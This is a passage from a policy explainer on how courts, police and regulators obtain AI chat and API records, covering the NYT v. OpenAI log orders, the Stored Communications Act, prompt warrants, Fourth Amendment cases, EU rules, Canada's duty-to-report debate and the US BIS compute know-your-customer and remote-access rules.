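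Even a complete download log identifies only the first recipients. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, its first large open model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum as a torrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another. Meta's list of approved applicants couldn't be used to identify the people who copied the weights through the torrent.

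## Court orders and warrants for AI usage records

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles to train AI models without permission. The lawsuit led a court to demand millions of users' ChatGPT conversations, which shows that a court can demand logs a company has kept even when the plaintiff isn't trying to find out who used the service.

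### From a copyright claim to 20 million chats

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times wanted the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI usually erased a conversation 30 days after the user deleted it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025), OpenAI kept deleted chats and many API requests and their responses under the order. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose text OpenAI had not stored.

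OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the few it deleted could add little. In an order of 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York replied that the Times had explained from the start that the logs were relevant because the outputs themselves might infringe its copyright. OpenAI objected again in June, in a filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the court approved an agreement between the two sides in October that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs, with some exceptions.

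By then the dispute had moved to which logs the Times could see. The Times first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It said 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones.

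The sample is a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI had to remove identifying information before handing it over. The company objected that whole conversations disclose much more than single questions and answers, and compared the demand to eavesdropping on an entire conversation rather than five seconds of it. Judge Wang rejected the proposed search. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

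OpenAI had kept these chats to run its service, and the Times wanted them as evidence about copyright. Anyone with a valid legal claim can try to obtain chats for another purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI published instructions for serving subpoenas for user data in civil cases. A company can keep a promise to delete text after 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve the text before then.

De-identified chats no longer show which account sent them, so they are of limited use to a government that wants to find a particular user, though some will still contain names or employers. But OpenAI holds the originals, and a criminal investigator can ask for those under a different law.

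### What the Stored Communications Act allows

That law is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 US statute that limits what communications and computing providers may disclose to the government. It has separate rules for disclosures that a provider volunteers and those that the government compels.

In general, a provider that serves the public may not voluntarily disclose its customers' content to anyone, or their other records to the government. The exceptions include disclosures with the customer's consent, reports of child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, and disclosures necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. The last exception could plausibly cover Anthropic's reports to the authorities about companies copying its models.

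The ban on volunteering non-content records applies only to disclosures to US government bodies. The statute therefore lets a provider share account details with another company, such as a rival developer tracing the same group of accounts, though the provider's contracts and other privacy laws may still forbid it. The ban also doesn't apply to firms that don't serve the public. In the earlier reseller example, the manufacturer could voluntarily give the police its own assistant's logs, while the developer probably could not.

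To compel disclosure, investigators need stronger legal authority for more revealing records:

| What investigators want | What they need | Fields in the earlier log example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber details: name, address, payment method, session times, assigned network addresses | Subpoena | The name behind the account; the network address |
| Other non-content records | Court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Probably the model, token counts and caller's tag |
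| Content | Warrant from a judge, based on probable cause | Prompt and output |

Records that name the account holder are the easiest to obtain because a prosecutor can usually subpoena them without asking a judge first. However, the name may belong to a reseller or a theft victim.

The statute protects content less than the table suggests. It still lets the government use a subpoena, with notice to the customer, to get some stored messages, including those more than 180 days old. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers now insist on one. Microsoft requires a warrant or its local equivalent for any content, as does OpenAI under its policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026.

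In an emergency, a provider may choose to disclose either kind of record without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure can't wait. OpenAI asks the requesting officer to explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would prevent the harm.

Investigators can also tell a provider to preserve a customer's existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or order, and can renew the request for another 90. Such a request is much narrower than the order in the Times case, which covered the future chats of people who weren't suspected of wrongdoing. It can't recover prompts that the provider has already deleted.

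### The dispute over coverage

The Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress wrote decades before today's chatbots, applies only to two kinds of service providers. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive communications, and a "remote computing service" offers computer storage or processing to the public. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the law on access to AI records as unsettled.

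In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that AI companies fall into at least one of these groups. She points out that courts have accepted for over 20 years that visiting a website sends an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries and text typed into online forms as content. Prompts look very similar, and a model's answer also fits the statutory definition of content because it concerns the substance of the exchange. She also cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law specialists, who reach a similar conclusion about prompts from the history of the legislation.

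The strongest doubts about whether the SCA protects chat histories come from its detailed wording. For communication services, the main protection covers text in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage during transmission or a backup copy. A chat history that a user returns to for months isn't clearly either. For computing services, the protection covers content that the provider keeps solely to store or process it for the customer, and only if the provider isn't authorised to access it for other purposes. A developer that trains new models on its customers' chats arguably has that authorisation. A court could therefore reach the odd result that the SCA protects a business whose contract forbids training but not a consumer who agreed to it.

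If an AI company falls outside the SCA, the statute doesn't stop it from voluntarily giving records to the government, and investigators could try to get prompts with an ordinary subpoena. Users would then depend on the Constitution and the company's own policy for protection. OpenAI requires a warrant for content, while xAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

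Federal agents seem to assume that the SCA applies. In the warrant case described below, the agent's sworn statement cited the SCA's provisions on both kinds of service, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may just have copied the wording from his usual template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so the law it cited isn't public. The two warrants show that agents have been cautious, but neither led to a court ruling on whether the SCA applies.

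### From a prompt to a person

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records became public in October 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, he described his use of ChatGPT, including particular prompts and the answers he received. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

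In the case discussed in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), investigators had the contents of ChatGPT conversations and asked OpenAI to identify the account they came from, whereas they normally start with a known account and request its contents. They requested the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI provided a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. Pfefferkorn notes that nobody outside the case knows what the spreadsheet contained, so it is hard to tell how much it helped to identify him.

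The method worked with content that had little value as evidence of the crime. A long, unusual answer is almost unique, so it can identify the account that received it. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because it was very unlikely to match the wrong person. She contrasts it with a demand to identify everyone who searched for a street address, a group that might include an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

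A broader warrant would cover every account that sent a certain kind of prompt, such as questions about a particular pathogen. Pfefferkorn calls these "reverse prompt warrants". Most of the people they identified would probably be innocent, as with the flagged accounts described earlier. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns. It isn't clear how the company would apply that rule to a warrant that describes a prompt and matches 500 users.

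Governments are requesting AI records much more often, according to published figures, though the number of requests is still small. Bracketed figures in the table are requests that led to disclosure, where the company has published them.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
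| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page add up to 794 requests, about 11 times as many as in the second half of 2024. Nearly four in five were for non-content records, which show who held an account or how someone used it but don't include the text of conversations.

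The figures for late 2025 show no sign of mass searches. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests, covering 84 accounts. If each request covered at least one account that no other request did, no single request exposed the content of more than 23 accounts. The 146 non-content disclosures covered 307 accounts, an average of about two each.

Anthropic received far fewer requests than OpenAI and refused or couldn't answer many of them. Agencies also sent it seven requests to preserve data on 29 accounts. Anthropic encourages agencies to ask the customer directly where possible, which could alert a dishonest customer to the investigation. Neither company's figures would include demands sent to a reseller, or to AWS for prompts processed on Bedrock, so the number of government requests about Claude and ChatGPT is probably higher than they report.

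### What the Fourth Amendment adds

Congress can change the SCA, but it can't remove the minimum protection set by the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The police generally need a warrant for a search, and a demand for records counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

For a long time, people had little constitutional protection for records that companies held about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the bank that information. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

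In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained at least seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than a list of phone numbers, and that the suspect hadn't really chosen to share them because carrying a phone is a practical necessity.

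The U.S. Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating an armed robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

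The Court held, six to three, that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's optional location service. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that constitutional protection doesn't depend on how much information the police take, and that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something.

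Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) says the decision settles significant uncertainty about location data stored in the cloud. It doesn't mention AI prompts, but the Court's reasoning fits them well. The majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. A chat history is at least as personal as a calendar, and many people now use chatbots for things they would once have written in a diary or asked a doctor.

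A prosecutor could answer that people want the AI company's computers to read and use their prompts, whereas a location record is a by-product of carrying a phone. In *Smith*, the Court refused to treat automatic telephone equipment differently from a human operator, so a prompt wouldn't be protected merely because only a machine reads it. The customer has also usually agreed that staff may review some of the text. But I don't think these points defeat the comparison with email, because email companies also scan messages automatically for spam and illegal images. Courts will probably require a warrant for an individual's chats.

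The argument is less clear for a company's API traffic. Kagan's opinion is about people doing ordinary things on their phones. A business that sends a million automated requests a day under a negotiated contract is in a different position, and courts have often given companies less privacy protection than individuals.

Activity records have much weaker protection. The account holder's name and card number are similar to the bank records in *Miller*, and since *Carpenter*, federal appeals courts have generally refused to require a warrant for the network address behind an account. A long log could be treated differently. Months of timestamps and network addresses from a phone app can show when someone sleeps, where they travel and when they were working on something, so a defendant could argue that the log is as revealing as the phone location records in *Carpenter*. If a court agreed, *Chatrie*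 would make it hard for the government to avoid the warrant requirement by requesting only one day of records at a time.

The third-party doctrine may not last. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have reached it by asking whether the records were Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects". He also asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through apps. The majority didn't say that it did, and the doctrine remains the law for bank and telephone records.

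*Chatrie* also left open whether the geofence warrant was valid, which will matter for reverse prompt warrants. A warrant must describe what the police may search and be backed by good reason to expect evidence there. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that the warrant's second and third steps failed this test because the police chose whose data to examine without returning to a judge. She noted that the police had first asked for detailed data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

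A similar process for AI logs could work better if a judge approved each step. The provider would first report how many accounts matched a prompt, then supply a few details about them under random codes, and name an account only after a judge had seen why it stood out. The separate identity store described earlier would make this easier. A request about an unusual prompt that matched one account could go through all three steps quickly, while a request that matched 500 accounts might stop at the first.

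Companies can also change what they store so that they have no records to hand over. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, and it received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI developer could similarly move chat histories onto users' devices, but it would lose much of its own ability to detect misuse.

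Many of the users governments most want to identify are foreigners abroad with no substantial connection to the United States, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect such people. The Stored Communications Act has no such limit, so a prosecutor still needs a warrant to get a foreign customer's prompts from a covered US provider, though intelligence agencies can get them another way.

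### Records in other countries

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what data a company may keep and where it may send it. A developer needs a legal basis to keep a European user's prompts. If that basis is its legitimate interest in detecting misuse, it has to show that keeping them is necessary for that purpose, and it can't keep them longer than the purpose requires. This makes it hard to justify storing everyone's text for years in case a government asks for it. European courts have also struck down laws that forced telephone companies to retain everyone's records.

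Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order by itself justifies sending personal data abroad only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty, though a company may be able to rely on another ground for the transfer. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, however, requires US providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. A company that receives a US warrant for a European's chats may therefore have to violate one of the two laws or ask a US court to consider the conflict.

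OpenAI's corporate structure affects how often this happens, because a separate Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under OpenAI's policy, police outside Ireland must normally request those users' data through diplomatic or other government channels, though the Irish company may sometimes answer them directly. A US court might still decide that the American parent controls the Irish company's records, depending on how the two share systems and staff.

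The European Commission has put the average time for a treaty request at ten months, while a preservation request to OpenAI lasts 90 days and can be extended once for another 90. Even if OpenAI receives that preservation request on the day of the offence, it may delete the prompts about four months before the treaty request is complete. It is more likely to still have names and billing records.

Two newer systems are faster. The CLOUD Act lets the US government make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American providers in serious cases, as long as the orders don't target Americans or people in the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU has been negotiating one.

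The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Prosecutors can request subscriber details, and data needed only to identify a user, for any criminal offence. Orders for traffic data and content generally require a judge and an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Much like the SCA, the regulation makes identifying data easier to obtain than content.

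The regulation may also not cover every AI service. Besides communication services, it applies to services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a "defining component". A chatbot that saves a searchable history may qualify, but an API that returns an answer and discards the text probably doesn't, though it would also have little content to hand over.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States for intelligence purposes, without an individual warrant for each target. The agencies send directives to "electronic communication service providers", a term that already included both kinds of service in the SCA. When Congress renewed section 702 in April 2024, it added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to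 transmit or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

Under that wording, an AI developer would find it very hard to argue that it isn't a provider, whatever a court decides about the SCA. The definition also seems broad enough to include a firm that only rents out chips. Congress set the 2024 version to expire after two years, in April 2026, so anyone relying on the wording needs to check the text now in force.

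This may be the US government's most powerful authority for identifying foreign users of American models, because it covers content and most of the process is secret. Almost nothing is public about its actual use. Anthropic reports national security requests only in broad bands and with a delay. For 2024, it reported receiving between 0 and 99.

### Tumbler Ridge and a duty to report

All these laws deal with government requests for records. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, six of them at a school. According to DW, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and hadn't told the police.

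O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning" and banned the account without referring it. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account after the attacker's name became public.

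Canadian ministers said they would regulate if OpenAI didn't change its practices. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, used the case to argue for bringing chatbots under Canada's planned online-harms law. The argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI had evidence that worried its own staff, but the police, who might have known other things about the person, never saw it. Banning the account did little, since the attacker could open another. OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today.

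In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) replies that a low legal threshold would expose people to police investigation for what they write in private, and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also doubts that the duty could be limited to chatbots, because other companies handle people's emails, messages and stored documents. He would instead require companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and how many times they do so each year.

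The scale of these services supports his concern. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If OpenAI referred one in 100,000 of them, police forces would receive 8,000 names a week, nearly all of them people who were never going to hurt anyone. A duty limited to cases in which a trained reviewer believes that someone may be planning serious violence would produce far fewer referrals. It might also have covered the account in Tumbler Ridge, though that was harder to judge in June 2025 than it is now.

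A Canadian duty to report could also conflict with American law. If the SCA covers OpenAI, the company can voluntarily disclose a user's chats only under one of the law's exceptions, and the emergency exception requires a danger that can't wait for legal process. Reviewers who had found no imminent plan would have struggled to meet that test. Canada could require OpenAI to report only the account and let the police seek the conversations through a court, but the police would then have to judge the danger from a name and the company's brief description.

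## US customer-identification rules for rented computing power

A subpoena or warrant can produce only the records that a provider has. The US government has twice tried to make companies that rent out computing power find out more about their customers in advance. BIS proposed the first set of rules in January 2024 and doesn't appear to have finalised them. The second set took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers far fewer customers than the first but requires more information about who owns them.

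### What BIS proposed in 2024

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify their foreign customers' identities. The term covers rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who had been renting American servers for their attacks and giving them up before investigators could identify them.

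BIS published its proposal three years later. Every US provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, and would have had to record each foreign customer's:

- name and address, and for a company, the people who ultimately own or control it
- means and source of payment, such as a card or account number
- email address and telephone number
- IP addresses, with the date and time of each access to the account

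Providers would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. To find out which customers were foreign, they would have had to ask all of them, including Americans.

The first three items are identity records, which mostly help show who controls an account. The last is an activity record, which investigators could have used to link accounts that shared a server or to notice when someone new took over an account. None of these records would have shown what a customer was doing with the machines.

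BIS also tried to require foreign companies that resold American computing power to have their own identification programmes. US providers would have had to check that each reseller had a programme and cut off any that didn't comply. Investigators would still have had to ask each firm in the chain for its records, but each would have had a verified name to give, which many resellers now lack.

The AI part of the proposal came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction by a foreign person that could result in training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. In the report, the provider would have named the customer and described the training run, including its expected size and dates.

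A provider normally can't read its customers' code, so it could hardly have judged whether an unfinished model would be good at hacking. Biden's order avoided this problem with a temporary test based on size. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the order's threshold of 10^26 operations applied here too, along with a requirement for a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100 chips running at their peak 8-bit speed. A provider could recognise a rental of that size from its own invoices.

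### Where the idea came from, and what happened to it

Egan and Heim's 2023 paper made the fullest early case for overseeing AI through know-your-customer checks by compute providers. They wanted providers to verify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records on them and report risky ones to the government. The paper came out the same month Biden signed his executive order, so it may have had little effect on the order's text. The identity checks date back to the 2021 order, which was about hacking.

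BIS combined the two ideas but left out the limit that Egan and Heim considered important. It would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, including someone trying out a small server for free, but reports on only the largest AI training runs.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the direct basis for the reports on AI training. He left his own Order 13984 in place, so BIS could still have finalised the identity checks, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The November 2026 rule doesn't revive the checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) shows that the bureau instead amended its export regulations, which are separate and have a different legal basis.

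### Two objections to the proposal

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which limits what providers may disclose to the government, bars some of the disclosures BIS wanted. An agency can't override a statute with a regulation. The objection is strong for companies that rent out chips, because the SCA covers "computer storage or processing" for the public, which is close to what they sell. The SCA is easier to apply to them than to chatbots.

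The objection is weaker against the record-keeping requirement. The SCA restricts what a provider discloses, so BIS could probably have required providers to verify customers and store the results. The reports on AI training were the problem, because they would have sent a named customer's details to the government without a subpoena.

The SCA allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so providers could ask for consent in their contracts, but a court might doubt that this consent was voluntary if the government had told every provider to demand it. It would be better to divide the report into two steps. The provider would first describe the training run without naming the customer. If the run looked worrying, BIS could then use a subpoena, as the SCA allows, to get the customer's name and payment details. The subpoena might take a few weeks, but a training run of 10^26 operations usually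 lasts months.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against broad know-your-customer requirements in November 2026. The 2024 proposal shows why someone might agree. Hardly any of the foreign customers it covered could have trained a frontier model, yet providers would have stored payment details and login times for all of them, creating an attractive target for thieves. The checks would have cost small providers proportionally more than Amazon. Some honest foreign customers would probably have moved to providers in other countries.

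The checks would also have been weakest against the people the government most wanted to find. Verification makes it harder to use false accounts and stolen cards, as in the copying campaigns Anthropic described, but a determined company can pay someone with genuine documents to open an account.

Banks already have similar duties, and their experience suggests that these rules could also produce too many reports. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Investigators can search that many reports for a name they already have, but they can't follow up on each one. Like banks, cloud providers would have a reason to over-report if they faced penalties for missing a suspicious customer.

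The best answer to most of these objections is a threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed. If only customers who rent thousands of chips must prove who they are, few individuals are affected, and the cost of checking is small compared with the rental bill. BIS also planned to exempt providers that ran a good enough programme for detecting abuse. But a high threshold would abandon the original purpose of Order 13984, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. The government can't have both narrow checks and a register of everyone who might attack a computer network, yet the 2024 proposal tried to serve both aims with one list of customers.

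### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is narrower and mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips abroad instead of buying them, which US export controls restrict. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there supplied computing power to China. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the bureau's current term for artificial intelligence.

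The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to computing power with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. BIS already used TPP to classify chips. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

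National Law Review calculates how much hardware it takes to pass the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low for a company that trains frontier models but high for almost everyone else. Renting 757 H100s would cost about $20 million a year at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Running all year at the realistic speed assumed for the fine-tuning example, they would perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount in Biden's order. But they could complete that fine-tuning job in 23 minutes, so a restricted company could stay below the threshold and still fine-tune a large open model thousands of times a year.

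The threshold measures capacity, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for five years doesn't. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of how much training a customer can do, but it makes the rule easier to apply, because a data centre operator knows before the work starts how many chips it has promised the customer.

BIS will consider licence applications for these rentals case by case rather than banning them. It exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS now reviews some direct sales to China by the same case-by-case standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced that policy in January, and its conditions include customer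 checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), the policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The H100 is below both limits. A Chinese company could therefore face much the same standard for importing H100s as for renting 758 of them in Japan.

### Whose customers count

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the bureau's list of arms-embargoed countries. The list's 22 countries include China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore company with an ultimate parent in Shanghai is therefore restricted. Unlike the deemed-export rule described earlier, this test does not depend on the citizenship of a company's staff, so employing Chinese engineers does not make a Japanese company restricted.

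BIS expects records that go beyond this test and show whether anyone in those countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any part of the data centre's customer base. The bureau's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people in these countries own or control, whereas most law firms describe only the headquarters test. A joint venture with a 40% Chinese shareholder should therefore appear in the data centre's checks, even though its computing power may not count towards the threshold. The data centre's lawyers would probably want to ask BIS whether it does.

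An operator also can't stay below 12 million by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital connection can be enough to link them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Doing this carefully might reduce the total that counts, but the company would lose some of the efficiency of running its sites together.

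The BIS definition counts the computing power available at one data centre or group of linked ones, but doesn't clearly add together what a restricted company rents from unrelated operators. Each operator may have accurate, complete records and still not know what the company rents elsewhere. Only a government or someone else with access to several operators' records could calculate the company's total.

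### Six hundred chips, then two hundred more

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore gives its real name and rents 600 H100s from a data centre in Japan. Later, a reseller rents 200 more from the same data centre and supplies them to another subsidiary of the Chinese company.

| Customer in the data centre's records | Company that uses the chips | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary | Singapore subsidiary | 600 | 9,499,200 |
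| Reseller | Second subsidiary of the same parent | 200 | 3,166,400 |
| Total for the Chinese parent | Both subsidiaries | 800 | 12,665,600 |

The first rental is about 2.5 million units below the threshold, and the second takes the total above it. The reseller's involvement doesn't prevent this, because the rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, as a second article in the National Law Review (2026) explains. If the reseller had rented newer B200s, 70 would have been enough to cross the threshold.

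The data centre's customer list shows one restricted company, with 600 chips, and one reseller. The data centre will discover the problem only if it asks the reseller who is using the other 200 chips, gets a true answer, and finds out that the two subsidiaries share a parent. Investigators had to follow the same steps in the API example, but the data centre has to follow them before anyone suspects wrongdoing.

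The result could still depend on whether a data centre must combine the access of separate restricted customers. BIS didn't make this clear, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The case for combining access is strongest here, because both subsidiaries have the same parent. If BIS also combines unrelated restricted companies, a data centre with ten small Chinese customers could need a licence even though each is far below the threshold.

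If a supplier is about to ship the 200 chips and knows what they are for, the supplier needs the licence. BIS also treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer", even if the chips don't move. So if the chips are already in the data centre, the company that holds them needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres operated by American companies.

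If the data centre were in Singapore, another part of the rule would apply. It requires suppliers to get a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers that rely on this exclusion must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents and the number of chips. BIS will learn from these reports who has received the chips, but not who rents them.

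### When a data centre won't answer

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself simply by not asking. Under Section 744.24, a chip supplier that wants to show it lacks knowledge is also supposed to obtain information about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, keep it, and be able to give it to BIS.

Under this wording, a supplier needs to know how the data centre screens its customers and what it has found about who owns them, but may not need every customer's name. A cautious supplier will probably still ask for the names of the largest customers, because relying on a general assurance would be hard to defend if it turned out to be false.

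If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag. The supplier is then presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use, unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. The supplier can find other evidence, apply for a licence or refuse to sell. A data centre might resolve the doubt without naming its customers by showing that it is too small to exceed the threshold, because its covered chips and those at any linked site total less than 12 million TPP.

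This presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule, because it counters a supplier's incentive to know as little as possible about a profitable customer. A supplier that knows too little can lose the sale, so a data centre that wants Nvidia's newest chips has a good reason to question its resellers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may have to amend their contracts, because existing ones may not give them the right to ask for this information.

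The answers may still be false despite the presumption. A chip supplier can't directly see the data centre's customers and has to rely on the data centre's checks, which may rely on a reseller's. A shell company that conceals its Chinese parent could pass all of these checks. The records would then at least show investigators who had made the false statement and to whom.

Even when no licence is needed at the time of sale, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require one. Data centres that already supply restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing power have only 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date isn't enough, so their customers could lose access if the review is slow.

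### Ordinary API use and work for restricted companies

Section 744.24 controls access to computing power. It doesn't require a restricted company to get a licence before opening an API account and sending ordinary prompts, and it doesn't require model developers to log those requests for BIS. It would not have required Anthropic to identify the people behind the false accounts used to copy Claude.

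It can still affect companies that use rented chips to build or supply models. BIS considers more than the data centre's direct customer if that customer is training, or helping to train, a model for a restricted company. A Japanese consultancy that rents 800 H100s to fine-tune a model for a Chinese client would be covered, even though the client never uses the chips directly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns data-centre owners that this also applies to customers that provide models to restricted companies.

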